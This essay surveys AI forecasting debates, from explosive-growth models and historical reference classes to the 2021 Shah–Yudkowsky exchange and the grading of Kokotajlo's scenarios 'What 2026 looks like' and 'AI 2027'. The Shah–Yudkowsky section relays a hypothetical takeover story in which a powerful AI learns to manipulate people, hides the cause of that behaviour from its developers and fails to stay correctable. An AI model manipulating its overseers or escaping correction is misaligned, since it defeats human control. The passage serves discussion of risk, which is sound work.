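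The practical conclusion is that people should settle some questions before the acceleration starts, because there will be no time for trial and error once it has. Examples include keeping chip production spread across several democracies and agreeing on rules for property in space. Garfinkel's doubts about whether someone in 1750 could have helped the future apply less to this advice than to most, since he made an exception for choices that are hard to reverse. The advice assumes that people can recognise those choices in advance.

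### An economy with nobody to wait for

Steve Newman, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, thinks people exaggerate what AI will do in the next few years, but that it could make the world unrecognisable within fifty. In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he argues that crossing a threshold can change an outcome completely. A virus dies out if each patient infects 0.9 new people on average, but can sweep through a population if that number rises to 1.1. Newman puts the threshold for AI at the point where it can learn new jobs faster than the workers it displaces.

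He accepts that regulation, politics and shortages will slow AI down for a while, but offers a scenario in which it might eventually avoid them. In 2055 a company or government lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres, where nobody needs a permit or fears for a job. The robots mine, manufacture and double their number every year, reaching ten million after ten years. Better technology then halves the doubling time, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots and as many digital minds doing research, about a million times humanity's present effort.

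The arithmetic is correct, but Newman has assumed the hard part, a colony that can make everything it needs, including chips, and repair its own mistakes. The first robots would also have to leave from Earth, where they would still need permits. One reader objected to the long-run chart of world output that Newman uses to suggest a takeoff is near. On a logarithmic scale, the chart looks like a series of straight segments, and the segment since 1950 shows steady exponential growth. On that reading, output might eventually pass any given limit without doing so by 2050.

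The colony on Ceres is an extreme case of the growth models in which machines replace labour completely. Output then depends only on capital, *K*, and grows in proportion to *K*^*α*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the outcome depends on the exact value of *α*. Diminishing returns make growth fade if *α* is even slightly below 1, while output accelerates towards infinity if it is slightly above 1.

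This objection works well against forecasts of infinite growth, but less well against forecasts for the next few decades. If *α* is 0.95 and the owners reinvest a fixed share of output, the growth rate of the stock of machines falls by only about 30% by the time the stock has grown a thousandfold. Diminishing returns eventually slow growth much more, but only long after the world has changed radically. A more pressing doubt is whether machines can replace labour completely, since a single task that still needs people can hold back all the rest.

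### Choosing the reference class

Some people use the historical record without trusting any of these models. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", on which growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so one should give some probability to its happening again. This is sensible, but the precedents cannot supply that probability. Historians remember the farming and industrial revolutions because growth sped up, so these cases may suggest how large the next acceleration will be but not how likely AI is to cause one.

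Two forecasters who use no facts about AI can reach very different conclusions about whether it will greatly raise the growth rate of the world economy, because they compare it to different past events. A forecaster who treats AI as the latest in a line of major technologies can look at the years from 1950 to 2003, when jet airliners, container ships, computers and the internet all came into use. Hanson observed that growth in that period was fairly steady and that no single technology had much visible effect on it. On this base rate, world output keeps doubling every 15 to 20 years. A forecaster who treats AI as the next economic revolution divides those 15 to 20 years by a speed-up of between 50 and 250 and gets a doubling time of months or weeks.

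Treating AI as a new species changes the answer to a different question, whether humans will remain in charge. People kept control of every technology on the list. But when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, Neanderthals and several other human species lived across Europe and Asia, and none has survived as a separate population. Researchers still disagree about how far modern humans were responsible for their disappearance.

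Choosing between these classes requires identifying which shared feature produces the outcome and whether AI has it. In the experiments on structured analogies, people did better when they wrote down differences as well as similarities, and the differences matter most here. Computers didn't change the growth rate because they took over some tasks and people still had to do the rest. If AI does the same, it belongs with computers. If it can do nearly all the work, including making more AI, the economic revolutions are the better comparison. If it also pursues its own aims and people cannot correct it, the comparison with a new species becomes hard to dismiss. Engineers and economists can investigate each of these conditions, but history provides very little evidence about which ones AI will meet.

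### What a forecast of AGI assumes about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are mostly about history and philosophy, even when they appear to be about the technology. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

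In their account, anyone who takes a position has to answer three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle. Can intelligence exist outside living things, and would people recognise it? How far ahead does it make sense to predict? Will technology keep improving exponentially, improve steadily, or stall?

The last of these requires the strongest assumption about historical continuity. Transformationalists typically begin with computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades, and infer that technology as a whole does the same and will continue to. Kurzweil acknowledges that each technology levels off, but he holds that a steeper one always replaces it, and he extends the pattern back to the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini found a much older example in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams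 later applied the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

Skeptics can make the same kind of mistake. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition always levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve that levels off to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Expert surveys do not avoid the problem either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in 2014 to avoid depending on arguments like Kurzweil's, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and many may have shared Kurzweil's assumptions.

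Fisher and Severini make a strong case against the view that AGI is inevitable. They also point out that this belief can help to fulfil itself, because companies and governments that hold it will race to build AGI first. But they go too far in treating the course of technology as beyond scientific test, even though they cite a 2020 study's finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years as a problem for transformationalists.

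Falling research productivity is a serious problem for any forecast that merely extends a curve, but MacAskill and Moorhouse account for it. If research productivity halves every 13 years, keeping progress steady for a century requires about 200 times the initial research effort by the end, and making the same progress in a decade requires about 2,000 times. Their conservative scenario provides ten million times the initial effort. Their forecast depends far more on whether AI can do the research at all, which people can test as the systems improve.

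The burden of proof is also less one-sided than Fisher and Severini suggest. Someone who expects world output to keep growing at 3% a year is relying on continuity too, over a period that is very short by Hanson's standards.

### Normal technology and the people who live through it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, though not a minor one. They compare it with earlier technological revolutions, including the Industrial Revolution, and expect its effects to spread over decades while firms, workers and regulators adjust. Electric power is the usual example of such a delay. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but most American factories kept using steam for another generation or more, because owners got the full benefit of electricity only after rebuilding their factories around separate motors.

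People often find this view reassuring, since society came through the earlier revolutions and ended up richer. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison but disagrees that it is grounds for comfort. Farming produced more food, but according to the post it also brought about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives for most people, while rulers gained from larger populations and larger wars. Industry made goods cheaper, but death rates rose in crowded nineteenth-century towns, especially among children, until sewers and public health laws brought them down. In both cases the early effects were good, and most of the harm came later.

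The post's evidence is uneven. Its figure for factory employment in 1840, over a third of the British population, is far too high. That is roughly the share of workers in all manufacturing, most of whom worked in small workshops or at home. For further cases, the author asked a chatbot to name the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether each could plausibly have harmed most of the people it first affected. The author admits that the second question was leading and that the chatbot had named no harms when asked a neutral version. One reader commented that child labour and deadly cities were much older than factories, and that electricity and the telephone caused comparatively little suffering as they spread.

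Even so, the main claim about industry holds up fairly well. Historians find that life expectancy in England hardly rose between the 1820s and the 1860s, and that it was far lower in the worst industrial towns than in the country overall. A weaver born in 1790 who lost his trade to the power loom did not live to benefit from the prosperity of 1900.

The post also names technologies that helped people almost from the start, such as vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration. According to the post, this is because they do good directly, whereas technologies that change production or give some groups more power tend to benefit the powerful first. AI could include both kinds, since some systems could design vaccines while others replace clerks or watch a population.

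The estimate of how long the harm would last is much weaker. The post suggests that if the bad period lasted ten thousand years for farming and about a hundred for industry, AI might bring a single terrible year. This applies Hanson's method to suffering, with even fewer cases and looser dates. The post gives modest odds, two to one, that if AI has led to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it clearly did more harm than good for some period.

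### Conclusions that hold across the classes

None of the reference classes gives a reliable date for the change. Hanson's dates shifted by decades depending on how he counted, the year Adams predicted has passed, and the class of ordinary technologies includes both vaccines, which spread quickly, and electric motors, which spread slowly. The two-week doubling time depends on one class and one way of fitting the data, and the forecast of steady growth depends as much on leaving out the economic revolutions.

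The point about people who live through the change is easier to defend. Farming, industry and the spread of a new human species all harmed many of those they first affected, whatever came afterwards. Vaccines and refrigerators are exceptions, but anyone who argues that AI will be good for people now alive because technology has made the world richer has to explain why AI should resemble them.

Nearly everyone in this dispute also agrees that institutions change more slowly than technology can, but they disagree about whether this will slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, because AI takes effect only when organisations learn to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to advance faster than governments can keep up, and in Newman's scenario an entire economy develops without needing anyone's consent. Much therefore depends on how much AI developers can do without waiting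 for anyone else. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic system before doctors use it, but a laboratory that uses AI to improve its next AI needs hardly any outside permission.

Deciding in advance who may act in an emergency, and how fast, makes sense however quickly the change comes. Little is lost if it takes fifty years, and the preparation could matter enormously if it takes five. Detailed rules are riskier, because the people who write them may misunderstand the technology as badly as someone in 1780 who had seen steam engines used only to pump water from mines. Early detailed rules should therefore be easy to amend, unlike the US constitutional rule that gives every state two senators.

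## The demand for a concrete story: Shah and Yudkowsky in 2021

Hanson could forecast an economy that doubles every two weeks without describing what any person or machine in it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts such abstract forecasts, especially hopeful ones. On 6 November 2021 he argued the point online with Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

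Shah had been summarising Yudkowsky's earlier debate with Richard Ngo for the newsletter. He thought AI systems of limited ability might do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe, and he wished the debate had spent more time on this. Yudkowsky asked what such a system would concretely do. At the start of the transcript of their conversation, he said he asked because he believed an optimistic account of AI becomes much more obviously wrong once somebody describes specific events that would fit it, and that this is why optimists stay abstract.

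His example was "an AGI that just helps humans instead of replacing them". Its advocate may give true answers about its power and its safety while imagining a different system for each. If asked how powerful it is, the advocate may briefly imagine it handing over recipes for factories made of proteins that build microscopic machines, and reply that it could change everything. If asked how safe it is, the advocate may imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and reply that it is perfectly safe.

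People could have made the same mistake around 1800. Someone who promised that machines would "help weavers" might have been thinking of spinning machines, which supplied handloom weavers with cheap yarn and for some years brought them high wages. But the phrase also covered power looms, which later destroyed their trade. A listener could have separated the two promises by asking which machine was meant and what the weaver would be doing beside it, but would still not have known which to expect.

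### Feynman's brick

Yudkowsky thinks the habit of asking such questions is dying out, and he illustrated the habit with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman. Serebryany reprints Feynman's account in *BRICK, or «ESSENTIAL OBJECT»*. At Princeton, Feynman sat in on a seminar about *Process and Reality*, a difficult book by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The professor asked him whether an electron was an "essential object", one of Whitehead's technical terms. Feynman had not read the book, so he asked whether a brick was one. One man said Whitehead meant the individual brick, another said he meant what all bricks have in common, and a third said he meant the idea in the mind of someone thinking about bricks. More people joined in, and the discussion ended in chaos. The seminar's members had been meeting every week without testing the term on such a simple case.

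The story may be too neat. Serebryany suspects that Feynman came to see the events this way only when he wrote his memoirs. *Does the inside of a brick exist?* (2015), a post on a University of Richmond physics blog, warns readers not to assume the story is wholly accurate.

Feynman never got to ask his next question, which was about the inside of a brick. Nobody has seen the inside, because breaking a brick only produces new surfaces. The inside is therefore a theory that helps people understand bricks, much as the electron is a theory that helps them understand nature. He wanted to use the brick to clarify an abstract idea, not to get rid of the idea. The Richmond post adds that most interesting theories contain things nobody can observe, and that people believe in those things because the theories make successful predictions.

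Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for predictions of this sort. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on his own abstract idea of "consequentialism", which is roughly planning that works out what actions will lead to and finds ways around obstacles. Ngo wanted to know whether this was a well-defined concept or just an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that bold predictions are the wrong test for some ideas. He said people should ask how Newton knew that his calculus fitted the planets, rather than ask for proof that calculus was powerful in itself. That is a fair defence of calculus, but an optimist could use the same argument to exempt the idea of "AI that helps" from having to make bold predictions.

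### Three kinds of help

In the conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky distinguished three things that "AIs helping us with alignment" might mean.

| What the AI does | How much it would achieve | Yudkowsky's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Gives people a complete method for building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human | Enough to solve the problem | An AI able to do this would already be able to kill everyone |
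| Reviews research papers | Very little | Safe |
| Translates the numbers inside a neural network into human language | Some insight, but not enough | People would see the threat more clearly and still be unable to remove it |

To identify weak kinds of help quickly, Yudkowsky asked why nobody was already paying people to do the job. If better literature reviews could save the world, he argued, it would make sense to spend at least $50 million on them immediately. Shah said that spending $50 million on good research assistants didn't seem crazy, but agreed that this was not the main consideration.

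Shah meant the third kind of help, and he had already given three examples. In the first, an AI examines a neural network, experiments on it, and gives its parts names people can understand. In the second, it also works out how the parts fit together and rewrites the network as a readable computer program. In the third, it searches for inputs that make another AI system misbehave, so that developers can train or test the system on them.

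Yudkowsky answered that he could think of endless ideas like these, and that perhaps one in twenty would work. He said better insight into the systems would give people stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah pointed out that the third example does change the system. Yudkowsky did not think such changes would be enough.

Researchers have since built early versions of two of Shah's example assistants. In 2022 a team at DeepMind used one language model to find questions that made another give offensive answers. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in the much older GPT-2, though most of the explanations were poor. These results don't settle Shah's argument with Yudkowsky, which was about whether such help would be enough.

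Shah also denied that he was hopeful only because he usually spoke in abstractions. He said that stories of doom lacked concrete detail too. He could accept the part in which a hostile superintelligence designs a deadly pathogen, but nobody had told him how people came to build that superintelligence, or why its aims differed so much from theirs that everyone died. In his view, simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones sound implausible, whether they end well or badly.

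The history of horses illustrates this difficulty. "Machines will replace horses" is a simple story, but a breeder who acted on it in 1800 would have been wrong for a century. In a more accurate story, steam power creates more work for horses, the internal combustion engine later takes most of that work away, and people keep horses for pleasure. A listener in 1800 would have had little reason to believe this story over many others that were equally complicated.

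### A disaster told step by step

Shah asked for a story of doom that included how people built the system and how it went wrong. Yudkowsky started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and dozens of video games without access to their rules, and told Shah to suppose that something like it grew much more powerful. Shah asked what data the imagined system learned from. Yudkowsky said it played every video game, predicted text and images, solved puzzles on computers, and did simple physical tasks with robots and webcams.

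In the story, the system's developers argue about whether to let it trade stocks. Meanwhile they keep finding ways to get more out of less computing power, and the system begins to talk to people and manipulate them. Shah interrupted to ask what had caused this. Yudkowsky explained that the games had improved the system's planning, while the text had taught it a lot about the humans who wrote it. It could then work out that some of its tasks depended on what those humans did, and plan to influence them. He compared this to a program learning to play Super Mario Brothers by working out how the enemies behave.

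Shah thought this would probably happen more slowly but accepted that it would happen eventually. He asked why the developers would not react to such an obvious warning. Yudkowsky assumed they would, but said that although they could suppress the visible behaviour, they would not know how to remove its cause. The technology would also keep getting easier for everyone else, so even if they waited, somebody less careful would destroy the world. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment were that hard and nobody had arranged to stop the race.

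Shah then described how developers might avoid the disaster by training a system to answer messages on the internet and having users rate its replies, in the hope that it would learn what people want in general. Yudkowsky objected that a system able to save the world would face situations completely unlike those messages. He expected its ability to carry over, but not its *corrigibility*, its tendency to let people correct it or shut it down. Shah replied that robots trained to drive only blue cars would not necessarily be bad at driving red ones. He saw no particular reason to expect the method to be safe, but no strong reason to expect it to be unsafe.

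The next day Shah still thought they mainly disagreed about how hard alignment is. He asked for a more concrete account of why ability would carry over while corrigibility would not. Their colleague Nate Soares was less sure that this was their main disagreement, and suggested that each of them tell a full story, one in which things go well and one in which they go badly.

The added detail had clarified what Shah meant by help and removed a possible misunderstanding about how the disaster begins. But Yudkowsky's thesis implies that Shah should have become less hopeful as he filled in his account, and he did not. Yudkowsky could answer that Shah had described only modest tools, never an AI powerful enough to save the world. Yudkowsky's own story had a similar gap at the step Shah doubted most. He defended that step with general reasons about how minds work and his institute's failure to find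 a way around the problem, but he added no further events. A story can show which step is disputed, but whether that step would happen depends on how AI training works.

Detail also may not generally favour pessimists. Yudkowsky himself mentioned experiments in which people gave the same forecast for what they expected to happen as for the best case, because both times they imagined events going as planned. Imagining something fairly concrete made them too hopeful.

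### The cost of each detail

If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true. For the whole story to have a 90% chance, each step would need a chance of about 99%.

People often fail to make this deduction. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the psychologists left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake. The combination fit the description better than "bank teller" alone did, and people apparently judged that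 fit instead of the probability.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tried a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Forecasters also gave an average of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

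Students did the same with natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is much higher, and it raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

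Since no forecaster in Istanbul answered both versions of the question, nobody openly contradicted himself. Those asked only about the suspension may have failed to think of a plausible cause, in which case 0.14% was too low. The other group would then have learned of a possible cause from the story about Poland, and a forecaster who heard it could reasonably raise the estimate for a suspension. But the invasion and suspension together still could not be likelier than the suspension alone. In an earlier essay, *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky wrote that the forecasters should have recoiled from the word "and" and divided their estimate by at least four. He added that it might also have helped them to think of possible reasons for a break.

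*Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, explains the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that such errors largely disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error. Asking about frequencies is harder in diplomacy, because 1983 happened only once. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to provoke the error, so the results do not show how common it is elsewhere.

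### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster who knows the rule can apply it explicitly by giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) for AI that could perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

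| Step by 2043 | Chance | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for work equal to a human's | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% | 0.7% |
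| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% | 0.4% |

The estimates in the table multiply to 0.4%, though no single one is absurdly low. AI could still matter a lot, because the 0.4% excludes systems that do only office work or that do everything but at great expense.

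Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his objections and replies to them. One objection is that people underestimate the probability of the later steps because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones have happened. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. After surviving four stages, Trump would have been a much stronger candidate than he was when Silver made the forecast.

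Yudkowsky also objects that other routes may lead to the same result, so some of the listed steps may be unnecessary. People also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Someone who never assigns any step more than 80% can give a ten-step outcome at most an 11% chance.

Jefftk's post defends his own estimate of the chance that doctors of the future will revive people who had their bodies frozen. Yudkowsky had called this estimate an egregious example of the fallacy, but Jefftk had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had wanted the answer to be high. He argues that listing the steps protects people from overoptimistic planning, and that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many website visitors will become customers. But a business can measure each of those rates on thousands of visitors, while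 nobody can measure how often chip production grows enormously after someone invents cheap robots.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders addressed the objection about conditional probabilities, explaining that their 46% forecast for chip production would have been far lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps. The objection about other routes is more serious. One reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that automated research could advance explosively and then automate physical work, so the robots would be a result of powerful AI, not a separate obstacle. The reader also expected AI to transform the world long before it learned as quickly as humans.

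Removing the steps about robots and learning speed raises the result from 0.4% to 1.7%. If one also raises the 16% to 50%, on the view that automated research would make AI cheaper to run, the result is about 5%. The answer therefore depends on which steps are necessary, which multiplying cannot settle, so these changes do not show that 5% is right. More recent forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters moved their median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. That standard is easier to meet than the 2023 one because it leaves out physical work.

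The method can also produce low estimates of disaster. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarises a 2021 report in which Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of several steps and estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. A year later he raised it to over 10%. The estimate depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, its probability is about 33%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, also with an 80% chance each, the probability of catastrophe is about 67%.

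Someone who wants an event to look likely can list routes to it instead of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns against adding up the chances of many routes, each slightly overestimated. Ten routes with a 10% chance each add up to 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. According to the post, people seldom add the chances explicitly. They usually just call the case "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

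### What a story lets people check

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that an outcome is feasible. Telling a story in chronological order also lets people check whether a set of claims is consistent. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers within five years, for example, has to describe who buys what the machines produce, and may find that one prediction rules out another. Because AI 2027 is written as a series of dated entries, it has to answer such questions year by year.

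But a story describes only one route to an outcome, and the outcome's likelihood depends on every route to it. Tversky and Kahneman note that this makes plans look too likely to succeed. A plan succeeds through a series of steps that each look probable, so its success makes a good story, but it can fail in many ways that each look improbable.

The lack of a concrete story is also weak evidence against a general claim. Malthus could have asked Condorcet exactly what the extra billions would eat and where it would be grown. Any detailed answer would very probably have been wrong, but Condorcet was still right that the food supply would greatly increase.

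## Two AI scenarios checked against events: "What 2026 looks like" and "AI 2027"

When Shah and Yudkowsky argued about concrete stories of the future, they had none whose dates had passed. Daniel Kokotajlo has written two that readers can check against events. He published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and was the lead author of "AI 2027", published in April 2025.

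### A list, a button and a story

Kokotajlo's method grew out of a list of possible changes before AGI that he compiled in June 2020. To make the list, he brainstormed, asked other people, and read sources such as Ray Kurzweil's predictions and descriptions of projects at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The entries include powerful persuasion tools, drugs that keep researchers at their best, national megaprojects to build AGI, and nuclear war. Some look shrewd today, such as his observations that so few places made AI chips that one country might restrict research by controlling the supply, and that software able to complete code the way phones complete text messages could multiply programmers' output. But he also listed both rapid progress and stagnation in computer hardware, so some of the list was bound to come true.

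Such a list does more to discredit the assumption that nothing much will change. If it had thirty independent entries, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 4% (0.9^30). One would expect about three to happen, without knowing which.

Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal added a button that drew a random future from the probabilities the user typed in. It once gave Kokotajlo futures so wild that he decided his probabilities were too high. The draws didn't account for connections between events, so he also devised a slower procedure. The user enters probabilities for the next five years, presses the button, treats the result as history, revises the probabilities accordingly, and presses again.

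For "What 2026 looks like" he kept the procedure but dropped the random draws. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026, each time choosing what seemed most plausible to him. This answers one of Yudkowsky's objections to multiplying stages, because each year starts from a world in which the earlier events have occurred. But a history assembled from the most plausible years will contain too few surprises. If every year has a 30% chance of a great surprise, the most plausible version of each year contains none, yet the chance of at least one in five years is about 83%.

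### How the 2021 story turned out

Kokotajlo's story contains enough specific claims to grade as of late 2026.

| Claim in the 2021 story | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Models do better when they write out their reasoning in steps | This "chain of thought" became a standard technique from 2022 | Right |
| Developers gain by using more computing power when a model answers, as well as when they train it | OpenAI's o1 did this in 2024, and other companies followed | Right |
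| Single training runs cost $100 million | OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that | Right |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in October 2022 | Right, but dated too late |
| AI masters Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025 | Meta's program Cicero outscored most of its human opponents in late 2022 | Right, but dated too late |
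| AI-generated propaganda rises | No rise on the scale he described has appeared | Wrong |
| AI assistants do serious paid work in 2026, but the world economy grows no faster | Coding assistants earn billions of dollars a year, and growth remains ordinary | Right |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) lists the first four claims among Kokotajlo's successes. The corrected dates and the failed prediction about propaganda come from *Introducing AI 2027*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then conceded that this was not literally true. When Alexander praised the story again in an interview, Kokotajlo told him he was overdoing it and that the story had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong.

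This is an impressive record, but Alexander was Kokotajlo's co-author by then, and nobody recorded in 2021 how likely well-informed people thought each claim was. The record also has the same selection problem as that of the "Big Three" science fiction writers. Many people were guessing about AI in 2021, and readers remember this guess because it did well. AI 2027 is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could know how it would turn out.

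Kokotajlo had meant to continue "What 2026 looks like" to AGI and beyond. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he "basically chickened out" when he reached 2027. By then in the story, AI was starting to automate its own development, and he found the possibilities so confusing that he deleted the last chapter and published the rest. His correct forecasts therefore cover only the years before the change that interested him most. Someone in 1780 who correctly forecast five years of improvements to mine pumps would have shown skill, but not an ability to foresee railways.

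### A second attempt at an impossible task

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo worked with four others, including Alexander and Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. They drafted the whole story twice, one period at a time. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of role play, and on comments from more than a hundred people, dozens of them experts on AI or its governance. Alexander first saw the result as a giant spreadsheet and turned it into readable prose.

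"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents struggle with simple errands but become useful for programming. By early 2026 they speed up its algorithms research by 50%. China's leaders respond in the middle of that year by nationalising AI research, and late in the year the market for junior programmers is in turmoil. During 2027, AI advances from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

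*AI 2027* calls this kind of forecasting an impossible task, like predicting how a third world war would go in 2027 but with even less guidance from the past. The team thought it worth attempting for the same reason the American military plays out wars over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Specific predictions also let people judge years later who was right. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios. Alexander told Patel that he wanted to supply the "transitional fossils", meaning the steps between the chatbot with web search that most people saw and the AGI that the heads of AI companies were promising within a few years. Hardly anyone had described those steps.

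Alexander also said that such forecasts usually end in total humiliation. But the authors were much less sure of some parts than others. Their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they thought events might go up to five times faster or slower than they had written. All the predictions graded so far come from the 2025 and 2026 section, which they considered better grounded.

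### Sixty-five per cent of the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
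| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and a pace of 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two or three months later, but OpenAI took about six months, a pace of roughly a third to a half. On SWE-bench, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points over the previous best score of 72%, but the real gain was 2.5 points, a pace of about a fifth.

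The overall figure depends heavily on how one averages these results. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting all fifteen predictions equally would have given a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly rejected this because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it.

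METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's *time horizon*, the length of programming task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the system completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model that matches the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the team originally published, which contained an error. The first comparison is better for judging the model. Anyone judging the published forecast should use the second, because readers saw that graph.

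### The August grading

The pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 test scores. SWE-bench had been one of the worst results, so removing it probably accounts for some of the increase. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the new figure a poor guide to how accurate the scenario was from the start.

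Kokotajlo expects AI companies to reach what the team calls an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%. Those dates imply that the scenario reaches this stage about 20 months after it begins, since 20 months of progress would take about 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%. The date doesn't change much between the two rates, but both estimates assume that the rate will hold. In February the team had expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the next stage by most of a year.

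Kokotajlo moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of the grading. He gave more weight to three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and the speed-up AI gives programmers, and he was struck that all three produced similar dates. The team admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit its existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, had published no newer grading by early October 2026.

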